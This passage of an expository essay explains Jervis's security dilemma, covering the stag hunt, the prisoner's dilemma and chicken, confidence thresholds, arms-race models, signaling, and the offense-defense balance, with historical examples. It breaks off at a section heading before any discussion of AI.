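# Jervis's four worlds: offense advantage, distinguishability and cooperation under anarchy, with AI competition as a test case

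## Anarchy, the security dilemma and Jervis's question

The security dilemma in international relations is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A government that builds warships to guard its merchant fleet also gains the power to sink other countries' merchant ships, and those countries have to take that power into account whatever the government says the warships are for. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why this problem is severe in some circumstances and mild in others. He argued that its severity depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether the forces a state needs for defense differ from those it needs for attack.

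### States without a sovereign

Jervis starts from anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce agreements. The term does not imply chaos, since two states can trade, exchange ambassadors and live at peace for a century under anarchy. But if one breaks its word, the other cannot turn to a court backed by police.

Anarchy permits wars because no higher power stops a state that wants its neighbor's land. Jervis is more interested in the trouble anarchy causes for states that don't want anyone else's land. A status-quo state wants to keep what it has and would accept an arrangement that left everyone secure, while an aggressor would reject one because mutual security would stop it from gaining more. Jervis argues that even a world made up entirely of status-quo states may fail to reach mutual security, though all of them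 want it. Cooperation brings rewards if the others cooperate but may bring disaster if they don't, and with nobody to enforce a bargain, each government has to plan for the disaster.

### The stag hunt

Jervis uses a story from the *Discourse on Inequality*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to show how people who want the same thing can fail to get it. Rousseau imagines early humans who have just begun to notice that helping one another is sometimes in their own interest. A group of them hunts a deer, and each man sees that the hunt will succeed only if he stays at his post. When a hare comes within reach of one of them, he chases it "without scruple". Once he has caught it, he cares very little that his companions have lost their deer.

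Rousseau's hunters behave like this because they have no foresight. Jervis's hunters do think ahead, but the hunt can still fail. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so they would all be happiest if everyone stayed put, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. Jervis gives several reasons a hunter might doubt that they will, even though anyone who leaves gives up his own favorite outcome. Another hunter may not understand the situation, or may lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit. He may also be perfectly steady but suspect that a third hunter isn't. Talking about it can make matters worse, because a hunter who voices his doubts gives the others a reason to think he is about to leave, and therefore a reason to leave first, as he feared they would.

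Anyone who wants to reason from Rousseau's story has to fill in missing details. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that Rousseau never says how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everybody stays, or whether two men might chase the same hare. Skyrms supplies the simplest answers, which are that a man can catch a hare whatever the others do, he has no chance of catching a deer alone, and a deer is worth much more. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a boat with an oar each. They get where they want to go if both row, but a man who rows alone tires himself out for nothing.

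Jervis concedes that real hunters could find ways to hold the group together. States find this harder, for three reasons that don't apply to the hunters.

### What international politics adds

First, intentions change. A hunter needs his companions to stay at their posts for only an afternoon, but a state needs its neighbors to remain satisfied for decades, which no government can promise. Leaders who sincerely support the status quo cannot bind their successors or guarantee that they won't change their own minds, and new opportunities may tempt a state that wanted nothing before.

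Security can also seem to require control of land or resources abroad. A country that lacks raw materials for its factories needs to know that supplies will keep coming in wartime. Jervis thinks this partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War, and adds that the motive would disappear if some international authority could guarantee access. States also seek buffer zones, and each new buffer then needs protection of its own. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that each time he returned to the subject, about every five years, the "gateways of India" that Britain had to guard had moved further away from India. The Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a duty to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states, arguing that a mistake there could disturb Austria's peace. A state can thus expand only to protect itself, and its neighbors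 may have no good way to tell it from an aggressor.

The last difficulty is the security dilemma itself, which Jervis illustrates by a comparison with private life. Someone who is afraid of crime can move to a safer district, put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets. These measures may be expensive and may not work, but they alarm only criminals. States have few ways to protect themselves that don't alarm other states.

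Jervis's main example is the British navy. As an island, Britain should have been easy to defend, but it came to depend on colonies and on imports that had to arrive even in wartime. It therefore needed a fleet strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open and prevent a blockade. A fleet that could do this could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald explained British naval policy to the Japanese by saying that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis replies that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not British desires.

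The same fleet figured in the rivalry with Germany before 1914. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans knew, as the British tended to overlook, that in any quarrel Britain could seize German colonies and strangle German trade. Jervis also puts much of the blame for the enmity on Germany's ill-chosen policy, so this is not a clean case of two satisfied powers frightening each other. It does support the narrower claim that the British navy was an instrument of coercion whether or not anyone in London meant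 it to be one.

Leaders who miss this point make the dilemma worse. They assume everyone can see that their arms are for protection, so they conclude that a rival who objects must be planning an attack. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On that view, Soviet protest was evidence of aggressive intent. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited and legitimate grievances, and the resulting policy helped to destroy Europe. The security dilemma describes what can go wrong between status-quo states. A government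 usually cannot be certain that it is dealing with one, so the dilemma is not an argument for conciliating every rival.

### Why conflict is not constant

This argument seems to predict more conflict than actually occurs. If anarchy makes even satisfied states fear each other, and arming out of fear makes the fear worse, then states should be in constant conflict. Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Anarchy has been constant while fear and war have varied, so something else must explain the variation.

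In Jervis's judgment, the security dilemma after the Napoleonic Wars was acute for Austria but not for Britain, although both lived under the same anarchy. Britain was surrounded by sea and had a stable political order at home. It could watch disturbances on the Continent with some calm because it would still have time to stop an aggressor who had already shown his intentions. Austria bordered strong powers and feared that revolution abroad would spread to its own territory. By the time an aggressor had revealed himself, Austria would have been in grave danger, so it interfered early and often, and to protect itself it had to threaten or harm others.

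Jervis explains such differences in two steps. The first uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He reduces the situation to two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. In the hunt, a player cooperates by staying at their post and defects by chasing the rabbit. States cooperate by disarming or holding back, and defect by arming. Each player places a value, called a payoff, on each of the four possible outcomes. Two letters identify each payoff, with the player's own move first.

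A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, follows this scheme almost exactly. In it, the army weighed whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too.

| Payoff | Meaning for the player | Between two states | The memorandum, from Britain's side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | Both cooperate | Both disarm | Neither builds: not mentioned |
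| CD | I cooperate, the other defects | I am disarmed, the other is armed | Russia alone builds and gains a considerable "offensive advantage" |
| DC | I defect, the other cooperates | I am armed, the other is disarmed | Britain alone builds and gains a considerable "defensive advantage" |
| DD | Both defect | Arms competition and a high risk of war | Both build: money spent and nobody better off |

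The memorandum recommended building the railway. Jervis observes that its author never considered the possibility that neither side would build, which strongly biased the result. The memorandum also described a British railway to Seistan as defensive and a Russian one as offensive, though both would have run to the same place.

Two ideas from game theory help explain what the payoffs imply. The first is the dominant choice, which is better for a player whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would be happier still with two caps, and would take any cap over none. Each must decide whether to keep the cap or give it to the other. Keeping the cap is Bill's dominant choice, because it leaves him with two caps instead of one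 if Rose gives hers away, and one instead of none if she keeps hers. The same holds for Rose. So both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap.

The second idea is equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Bill and Rose are at an equilibrium when both keep their caps. Swapping is not an equilibrium, since either of them would gain by holding back at the last moment. In the stag hunt, as Skyrms explains, a hunter does best to hunt stag if his partner hunts stag and hare if his partner hunts hare. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria. Both hunters are better off at the one where they hunt stag, and they would reach it if each trusted the other to do the same. Trust would not produce a swap in a single exchange between Bill and Rose, because Bill would keep his cap even if he were certain that Rose was about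 to hand hers over. Whether rival states are in the hunters' position or Bill and Rose's depends on how they rank the four payoffs.

Within either kind of game, Jervis argues, cooperation becomes more likely when exploitation harms the victim less and benefits the exploiter less, when mutual cooperation brings greater gains and mutual defection does more harm, and when each side is more confident that the other will cooperate. But he thinks these considerations "leave the heart of the problem untouched." They can affect how willing a state is to risk cooperating, but they do not explain why making itself safer should make others less safe.

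The second step asks when an increase in one state's security reduces the security of others. Jervis's answer depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. When defense has it, a state can gain a lot of security while taking only a little from its neighbors. The second is whether a defensive posture differs from an offensive one. A state's posture is the weapons, forces and plans it adopts, as far as others can judge them. Where the postures differ, a state can protect itself with forces that threaten nobody. Together the two variables yield four possible worlds, from a "doubly dangerous" one in which offense has the advantage and the postures look alike, to a "doubly stable" one in which defense has the advantage and the postures differ.

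## Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma as models of arms competition

Two governments that must each choose between arming and holding back can rank the four possible outcomes in several ways, three of which are common in writing on arms competition. In all three, a government is better off when its rival holds back. The rankings differ on whether a government prefers being the only one armed to mutual restraint, and on whether it considers an arms race worse than being the only one unarmed.

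### Three rankings

The stag hunt has the ranking CC, DC, DD, CD. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their order makes the game a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state with these preferences would rather both sides disarm than be the only one armed. It arms only because it fears ending up with a payoff of 0.

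Raising the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 5 produces the prisoner's dilemma, ranked DC, CC, DD, CD.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, as Jervis puts it, there are offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. A government arms both because it is afraid and because it wants the upper hand. It need not seek conquest, since it still prefers mutual disarmament to an arms race and would give up its own ability to defect if the other side had to do the same. Both governments would therefore prefer an enforceable treaty to an arms race. In a stag hunt, they would not need enforcement if they trusted each other to cooperate.

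Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Its payoff order is DC, CC, CD, DD, which is the prisoner's dilemma ranking with the two lowest payoffs swapped.

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the game of chicken, each side would like to exploit the other, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Jervis thinks that states end up in this game when war becomes so destructive that giving way is better than fighting. A government that expects its rival to stand firm then has to back down, so each tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. It may commit itself publicly, or act as though it were irrational or did not understand the danger. A state can gain the same leverage by threatening to end cooperation that its partners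 value. Charles de Gaulle got what he wanted from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market.

### How much confidence cooperation takes

In the stag hunt, a government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Call that probability *p*. If the government cooperates, it can expect *p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD. If it defects, it can expect *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD. Cooperating is worthwhile when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which means that

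*p* × (CC − DC) ≥ (1 − *p*) × (DD − CD).

The left side is the loss from arming against a rival who would have held back, multiplied by the chance of facing such a rival. The right side is the loss from trusting a rival who arms, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for *p* gives the confidence threshold:

*p* ≥ (DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)].

With the stag hunt payoffs above, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A government that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will cooperate will still arm, even though it does not want superiority. If cooperating alone becomes less disastrous, so that CD rises from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, and the same government with the same estimate will cooperate.

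In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, a government's confidence that the other will cooperate does not change its best choice. With DC at 5, it gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects, so defecting is the dominant choice. In Chicken, unlike the stag hunt, greater confidence that the other will cooperate favors defecting. With the payoffs above, a government should cooperate only if it puts the chance that the other will cooperate at two thirds or less. Above that, it should stand firm and try for the 5.

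Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same threshold for the stag hunt in different notation. Each player may be a normal type, with stag hunt preferences, or a bad type that always defects. They point out that trust has to be mutual. If everyone knows that A is normal but A has too little confidence that B is, A will arm, and B will anticipate this and arm too. Even mutual trust doesn't guarantee peace when the two sides choose at the same moment, because mutual arming remains an equilibrium.

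Cooperation can be easier when A and B choose in turn. A moves first, and B copies whatever it sees A do, unless B is a bad type, which arms regardless. With the original stag hunt payoffs, A can no longer get 3 by arming alone, because B will see the weapons and arm too. Arming gives A 2 for certain, while holding back gives 4 if B is normal and 0 if B is bad. A will therefore hold back if the probability that B is normal is at least one half, instead of two thirds. But B may misread A's move. If B mistakes restraint for arming one time in four, A's threshold rises back to two thirds, and at higher error rates the threshold would be lower if both chose without seeing the other's move.

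### Repeated play

Rivals usually choose more than once. Suppose two governments play the prisoner's dilemma every year, with no fixed end, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. It will be low if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last.

Defecting brings 5 this year instead of 4, a gain of 1. In every later year it brings 2 instead of 4, a loss of 2. Those future losses are worth 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*w* / (1 − *w*). Cooperation pays if this sum is at least 1, and that requires *w* to be at least one third. For any prisoner's dilemma the condition is

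*w* ≥ (DC − CC) / (DC − DD),

which here is (5 − 4) / (5 − 2).

This makes cooperation possible but not safe. Suppose *w* is one half, and compare a government that follows the rule with one that defects every year. Two rule-followers each get a total of 8. A constant defector gets 7 against a rule-follower, which gets 2, and two constant defectors get 4 each. The ranking is now CC, DC, DD, CD, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt between long-run policies, and its confidence threshold is again two thirds. Jervis relies on this likeness when he analyzes the indefinitely repeated game in the same terms as Rousseau's hunt.

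Cooperation in the repeated game also depends on each side noticing a defection and surviving it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say the basic lesson of the repeated game is that cooperation depends on how precisely the players can monitor each other and how much weight they put on the future. Jervis recommends inspection so that defections are noticed. He also recommends splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal brings little gain and does the victim little harm. He thinks wars between status-quo states would be much more common if international politics did not usually consist of small transactions. If a surprise attack destroys its victim, nobody is left to punish the attacker, so a single-play game is the better model for that case.

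### Moving the payoffs

The conditions that Jervis thinks favor cooperation all appear in the threshold formula. In the original stag hunt, raising CC or CD by one point, or lowering DC or DD by one point, reduces the threshold from two thirds to one half. Each side's expectation that the other will cooperate is *p*.

Jervis emphasizes CD most, the payoff for cooperating when the other side defects. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States are usually harder to destroy than people. As Adam Smith told a friend who feared for England, "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." After 1815, Britain had a higher CD than Austria, so it could let others move first, and it preferred a loose version of the Congress system, the great powers' arrangement for managing Europe. Austria could not afford to wait and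 wanted the system to regulate most disputes.

The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb depended on the same payoff. Opponents of a crash program believed the United States had such a margin of safety that it would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Setting CD at 1 for the opponents gives a threshold of one half. Setting it at −10 for the advocates, with the other payoffs unchanged, gives a threshold of twelve thirteenths, about 92 percent. The two camps could therefore have agreed on how likely Moscow was to hold back and still have given opposite advice.

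Jervis also applies the idea to a proposed "safety net" for white residents of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, which would have guaranteed fair payment for the property of those who left. Many were willing to stay if most others stayed, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when fewer countries would take them and their property would sell for less. A guarantee for late leavers would therefore have made people more likely to stay. Jervis calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but he describes people who would stay if they were sure the others would. That makes it a stag hunt, which is why a guarantee could work.

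A state that is protected because it is stronger than everyone else can exploit its neighbors, since it has little to fear if cooperation breaks down. Jervis prefers a situation in which a state would not suffer greatly if the other cheated but would suffer heavily in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

The gains from exploitation, DC, are low when an advantage in weapons cannot bring political gains, or when nobody wants the available territory because it is poor, hostile or expensive to garrison. Conquest may also harm the conqueror later. Bismarck wanted to preserve the status quo after 1871, but his earlier wars had made other powers too suspicious to help him readily.

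To illustrate the payoffs for mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection (DD), Jervis cites Ethiopia's request in the 1970s for a guarantee that the Territory of Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railroad linking it to Ethiopia was already the best possible guarantee, because it earned the territory indispensable revenue. Trade by itself is weak protection against war, however. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the two went to war. Lowering DD can also change the game. If DD falls below the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects (CD), a prisoner's dilemma becomes Chicken, which gives players an incentive to threaten each other.

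A government can try to change the other side's payoffs as well as its own. Around 1960 some American defense analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack. A Soviet government less afraid of losing its missiles would have less reason to defect first. But the United States would lose some of its power to coerce, and the Soviet Union might use its new safety to pursue other ventures.

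Leaders act on the vulnerability and threat they perceive, so two states facing the same neighbor can believe they are in different games. After the First World War, France considered Germany more dangerous than Britain did and was willing to sacrifice more for security. It kept a larger army and reacted faster to German assertiveness. Jervis thinks France may have provoked needless hostility in the 1920s, but he doesn't conclude that the more relaxed attitude was right, since a state that adopts it risks having too few arms and conciliating an aggressor.

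### How fear spreads

If both governments know they are in a stag hunt, and both prefer disarmament, it is hard to see why rational leaders would fail to agree on it. Jervis's explanation relies on leaders misunderstanding the security dilemma. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that leaders who understand the dilemma perfectly can fail too, if each is unsure how much the other dislikes arming.

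In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost *c*, and if it alone builds, it also gains a small amount *m*. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*, which is larger than any possible cost of building. In the notation used here, CC is 0, CD is −*d*, DC is *m* − *c* and DD is −*c*.

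Each government knows its own cost but not the other's, which is drawn independently from a range that both know. The cost includes money and whatever the leader would rather spend it on, minus any private benefit such as the prestige of running a nuclear power. Most governments have costs above *m* and therefore have stag hunt preferences. A few, the committed defectors, have costs below *m* and will build whatever happens.

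Suppose a government thinks the other will build with probability *q*. It will build if its own cost is no higher than (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × *d*. Let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with *m* at 0.05 and *d* at 2. Five percent of possible governments are then committed defectors, because their costs are below *m*. A 5 percent chance of meeting one is enough to make every government with a cost below about 0.15 build too. That raises the chance of meeting a builder to about 15 percent, and at that level governments with costs up to about 0.34 will build. The next step raises the cutoff to about 0.71, and the one after that includes every government. Two governments are therefore certain to end up in an arms race, even if both would prefer to disarm and each thinks the other is very unlikely to be a committed defector.

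Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever the costs meet the multiplier condition, which requires F(*c*) × *d* to be at least *c* for every cost *c* in the range, where F(*c*) is the share of possible governments whose cost is *c* or less. At every level of reluctance, there are then enough less reluctant governments to frighten those at that level into arming. The arms race is therefore the only equilibrium for any gain *m* above zero, however small.

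The result depends heavily on the spread of costs. If there were only two kinds of state, committed defectors and ordinary stag hunters with a threshold of two thirds, a 5 percent share of defectors would not oblige anyone else to arm, because each hunter could be 95 percent confident of facing another hunter. Fear spreads in Baliga and Sjöström's model because there are governments at every level of reluctance. It stops spreading if low-cost governments are rare enough, or if both sides already have a good idea of each other's costs. It never starts if one side's preferences are common knowledge. Old rivals with good intelligence may well know too much about each other for fear to spread all the way. The model shows that rare aggressors can be enough to cause an arms race between rational states, but it does not show how often this happens.

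Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, find a similar chain when states are unsure about their situation rather than their rival's character. In their model, both states are in a prisoner's dilemma if offense has the advantage over defense, and in a stag hunt otherwise. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance between offense and defense. A state defects if its estimate is low enough to point clearly to a prisoner's dilemma. A state with a somewhat higher estimate must consider that its rival may have received a lower one. In their simplest examples, each state thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it defects too if the confidence threshold is above one half. The same reasoning then applies to every higher estimate in turn. Every state therefore defects, including states that are certain they are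 in a stag hunt and certain that their rival is certain of it.

No foreign ministry reasons through hundreds of such steps, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. In their examples, the threshold also determines whether this argument for universal defection works. It works with the original stag hunt payoffs, where the threshold is two thirds, but fails when CD is raised to 1, which lowers the threshold to exactly one half.

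### What talk can repair

Unenforceable promises seem useless here, because every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. As Baliga and Sjöström note, the game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that this makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt. They confirm that the obvious scheme, in which governments with low costs announce themselves as hawks and the rest as doves, would certainly lead to an arms race.

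In a stranger scheme that succeeds, Baliga and Sjöström divide governments into "very tough" ones with the lowest costs, "fairly tough" ones with slightly higher costs, and "normal" ones, which are nearly all governments when the gain *m* is small. Before deciding whether to build, each government announces "Hawk" or "Dove". The fairly tough governments announce Hawk, while the very tough and normal ones announce Dove.

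| Messages | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| Both say Hawk | Neither builds |
| One says Hawk, the other Dove | Both build |
| Both say Dove | Normal governments hold back; very tough ones build |

The fairly tough care most about matching what the other side does, so they say Hawk, which removes all doubt about what it will do. The very tough want the other side unarmed, so they hide their intentions by saying Dove. Because the fairly tough have said Hawk, there is a gap in the range of arming costs among the governments that said Dove. Fear cannot spread across this gap, so normal governments can trust one another. If committed defectors are rare enough, the probability of an arms race drops from one to almost zero.

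The drawback of this scheme is that normal governments sometimes disarm when facing a very tough one. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that works must carry this risk, because a committed defector will never reveal itself. They compare the scheme with famous negotiations. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913, and the Germans took a hawkish line. Hitler signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, which he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks. These cases illustrate the three types of negotiator but do not test the model, since someone who knows the outcome can assign the types to fit it.

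Talk also helps less when governments are uncertain about the situation. Acharya and Ramsay show that in their model, messages from only one side have no effect, and they find conditions under which an exchange between both sides also fails. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because each government would defect even if it believed the other's messages.

### Reassurance by deeds

A government that cannot prove its good faith with words may do so by taking a risk. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

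A game with two rounds of equal weight shows how this works. Trustworthy states have the stag hunt payoffs above, and untrustworthy ones have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A trustworthy state cooperates in the first round, and in the second only if its partner cooperated in the first. If *p* is the chance that the other state is trustworthy, opening with cooperation gives a trustworthy state 4*p* in the first round and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) in the second. Opening with defection gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and then 2 when the other side responds in kind. Cooperation is the better opening if *p* is at least two fifths, well below the two thirds that a single round requires, because it gives the state information about its partner that it can use in the second round.

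An untrustworthy state might also cooperate in the first round in order to cheat in the second. With these payoffs, it gains by doing so only if *p* is above one half. First-round cooperation therefore proves good faith when *p* is between two fifths and one half. Above one half it no longer does, and a government that wanted to prove its good faith would need a gesture that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral withdrawals from Europe at the end of the Cold War as gestures of this kind.

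In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Their results are evidence of how people respond to costly signals when an experimenter sets the payoffs, but governments have to guess at their own payoffs.

Kydd also concluded in the 2005 book that tragic spirals between two states that only want security are probably a small share of actual conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute this. In their model, two players meet repeatedly and take turns moving first, and the second mover occasionally misreads what the first mover did. If both sides know when a misreading has occurred, two normal players eventually learn to trust each other. If each side keeps its observations to itself, a single error can set off a long or even permanent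 conflict, because the side that behaved well doesn't know that it appeared hostile. Such conflicts can remain common even as errors become very rare.

### Where the preferences come from

The analysis above takes the payoffs as given. Ten years after his original essay, Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, counted that essay among the sources of a school of research and then criticized the school for taking preferences as given. He thought it had neglected how often states really face a prisoner's dilemma, how their preferences form and change, and how issues are posed. The Seistan railway memorandum, which leaves out the fourth outcome, is an example of what can go wrong.

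Scholars of that school said openly that they took preferences as given. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, writes that the contributors to a symposium on the subject "treat national preferences as sovereign" and ask which circumstances favor cooperation. This division of labor is reasonable, because a claim about what players in a stag hunt will do can be correct whether stag hunts are common or rare. Jervis's 1978 essay does let payoffs vary, and much of it is about what raises and lowers them. Baliga and Sjöström go further by letting preferences vary from one government to the next, but they do not explain why one leader enjoys nuclear prestige and another would rather fight poverty.

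The reply defends the theorems better than it defends their use in history. Two states that arm against each other may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or they may be in a stag hunt with too little confidence in each other, and their behavior looks the same from the outside. To tell which, a historian needs evidence of what each government would have done if it had been sure of the other's restraint. The difference matters for policy because reassurance can end an arms race in a stag hunt, but a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences will exploit it unless inspection and the threat of retaliation deter cheating.

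## What it means for offense to have the advantage

Whether two rival states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends a good deal on what happens to a state caught unarmed, and that depends on how hard it is to attack. Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

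An offense advantage lowers CD, because a state that holds back while its rival arms may lose its army and its land. It also raises DC, because a state that arms alone can take more with smaller losses. In the stag hunt used earlier, CD was 0, DC was 3, and a government had to be two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. If easier conquest lowers CD to −2 and raises DC to 3.5, the government must be 4 / (0.5 + 4), or about 89 percent, sure. If DC rises above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

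Strong defenses can also help an invader. Germany seized part of France early in the First World War and dug in, and the power of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. An invader doesn't get this advantage where defenses take years of peacetime work to build.

Jervis splits the balance between offense and defense into a question about money and a question about timing.

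### The cost of keeping up

In the sense that matters for arms races, defense has the advantage if a state can stay as safe as before by spending less than a dollar for each extra dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. To illustrate Jervis's argument with invented figures, suppose country A spends an extra $100 and country B spends enough to restore its old level of safety. B's new forces make A somewhat less safe, so A spends more in response.

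| Cost of offsetting $1 | First reply | Second | Third | Tenth | Total extra spending, both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | $50 | $25 | $12.50 | $0.10 | $200 |
| $0.90 | $90 | $81 | $72.90 | $34.87 | $1,000 |
| $1.20 | $120 | $144 | $172.80 | $619.17 | No limit |

At 50 cents, the replies shrink quickly. At $1.20, each reply is larger than the last, and the race continues until somebody runs out of money, negotiates or attacks. The middle row shows that spending can still be ruinous when defense has a slight advantage, even though the race is not endless. If *r*, the cost of offsetting a dollar, is less than 1, total spending is $100 / (1 − *r*), which becomes very large as *r* approaches 1.

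The arithmetic also holds only if each government wants just to regain the safety it has lost. Jervis adds the condition that status-quo states have reasonable security requirements. A government that insists on regaining three times the safety it lost will spend $1.50 instead of 50 cents, and can keep a race going even though defense is cheap. But if defense is far more potent than offense, each side can be content with forces much smaller than its rival's and largely ignore what the rival buys.

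### The value of the first blow

The question about timing is whether, given the forces on both sides, it is better in a crisis to attack or to wait and absorb the other side's attack.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses an example to show why the value of striking first depends on how easy conquest is. In the example, a surprise attack would reverse the ratio of forces between two states, from 2 to 1 against the attacker to 2 to 1 in its favor. If an army needs a 3 to 1 superiority to conquer its opponent, striking first changes little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after the attack. If an army needs only 1.5 to 1, the state that strikes first goes from being open to conquest to being able to conquer the other.

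Under those conditions a government that wants peace may still attack because it thinks the other side is about to. The other side can see this and so has a reason to attack first, which strengthens the first government's reason. Jervis calls this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a term from writing on nuclear strategy, and compares it to the situation of a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. The process resembles the spread of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, but a crisis leaves leaders only days or hours to correct a mistake. Even Bismarck, who once described preventive war as committing suicide from fear of death, said that no government would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment for a war it thought inevitable.

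When defense has the advantage, a state that fears attack does better to prepare for it than to strike first. Several states can prepare at once without alarming each other. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn claimed that ultimatums are too dangerous to issue because they are likely to provoke a preemptive strike. Jervis objects that this is true only when a state gains by striking first.

The answers to the two questions often go together. If a dollar of offense overcomes a dollar of defense and the two sides have equal budgets, both will probably buy offensive forces and find it attractive to use them first. But the answers can also diverge. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, yet neither was under pressure to strike first at sea. Winston Churchill threatened in a speech that German ships that did not come out to fight would be "dug out like rats in a hole". Everyone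 knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made this impossible, so when war came each navy prepared to defend itself.

### Short wars and early alliances

When offense has such an advantage that a first blow can cripple the other side, Jervis expects a quick, decisive victory with small losses, so war becomes profitable for the winner. The fear of losing could in principle push states into stable cooperation, but he thinks the temptation of winning makes this difficult.

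States also have to fight short wars with whatever they have ready at the start. Even a large, rich state cannot rely on its factories, because the war will end before their output reaches the army. It therefore keeps high levels of arms in peacetime and reacts quickly to a rival's increases, often before it has clear evidence of them. If there is no time to bargain for allies once war begins, states commit themselves in advance, and the system tends to divide into two rigid camps. Jervis is unsure whether this makes war more or less likely, though he thinks it raises tension and makes cooperation between the camps harder. Finally, statesmen who live with frequent wars learn to see aggression in ambiguous evidence, so more status-quo states mistake each other for aggressors and arm in response.

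Several effects on Van Evera's longer list directly affect agreements. When conquest is easy, a small violation of an arms treaty can produce a large threat, so states demand stricter inspection. They also become more secretive, because a lost secret could lead to their destruction, and so verification is hardest to get when they need it most. He also expects more preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks to avoid fighting on worse terms later. This differs from preemption, in which a state attacks because moving first brings an advantage or because it expects the enemy to attack.

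### Ground and weapons

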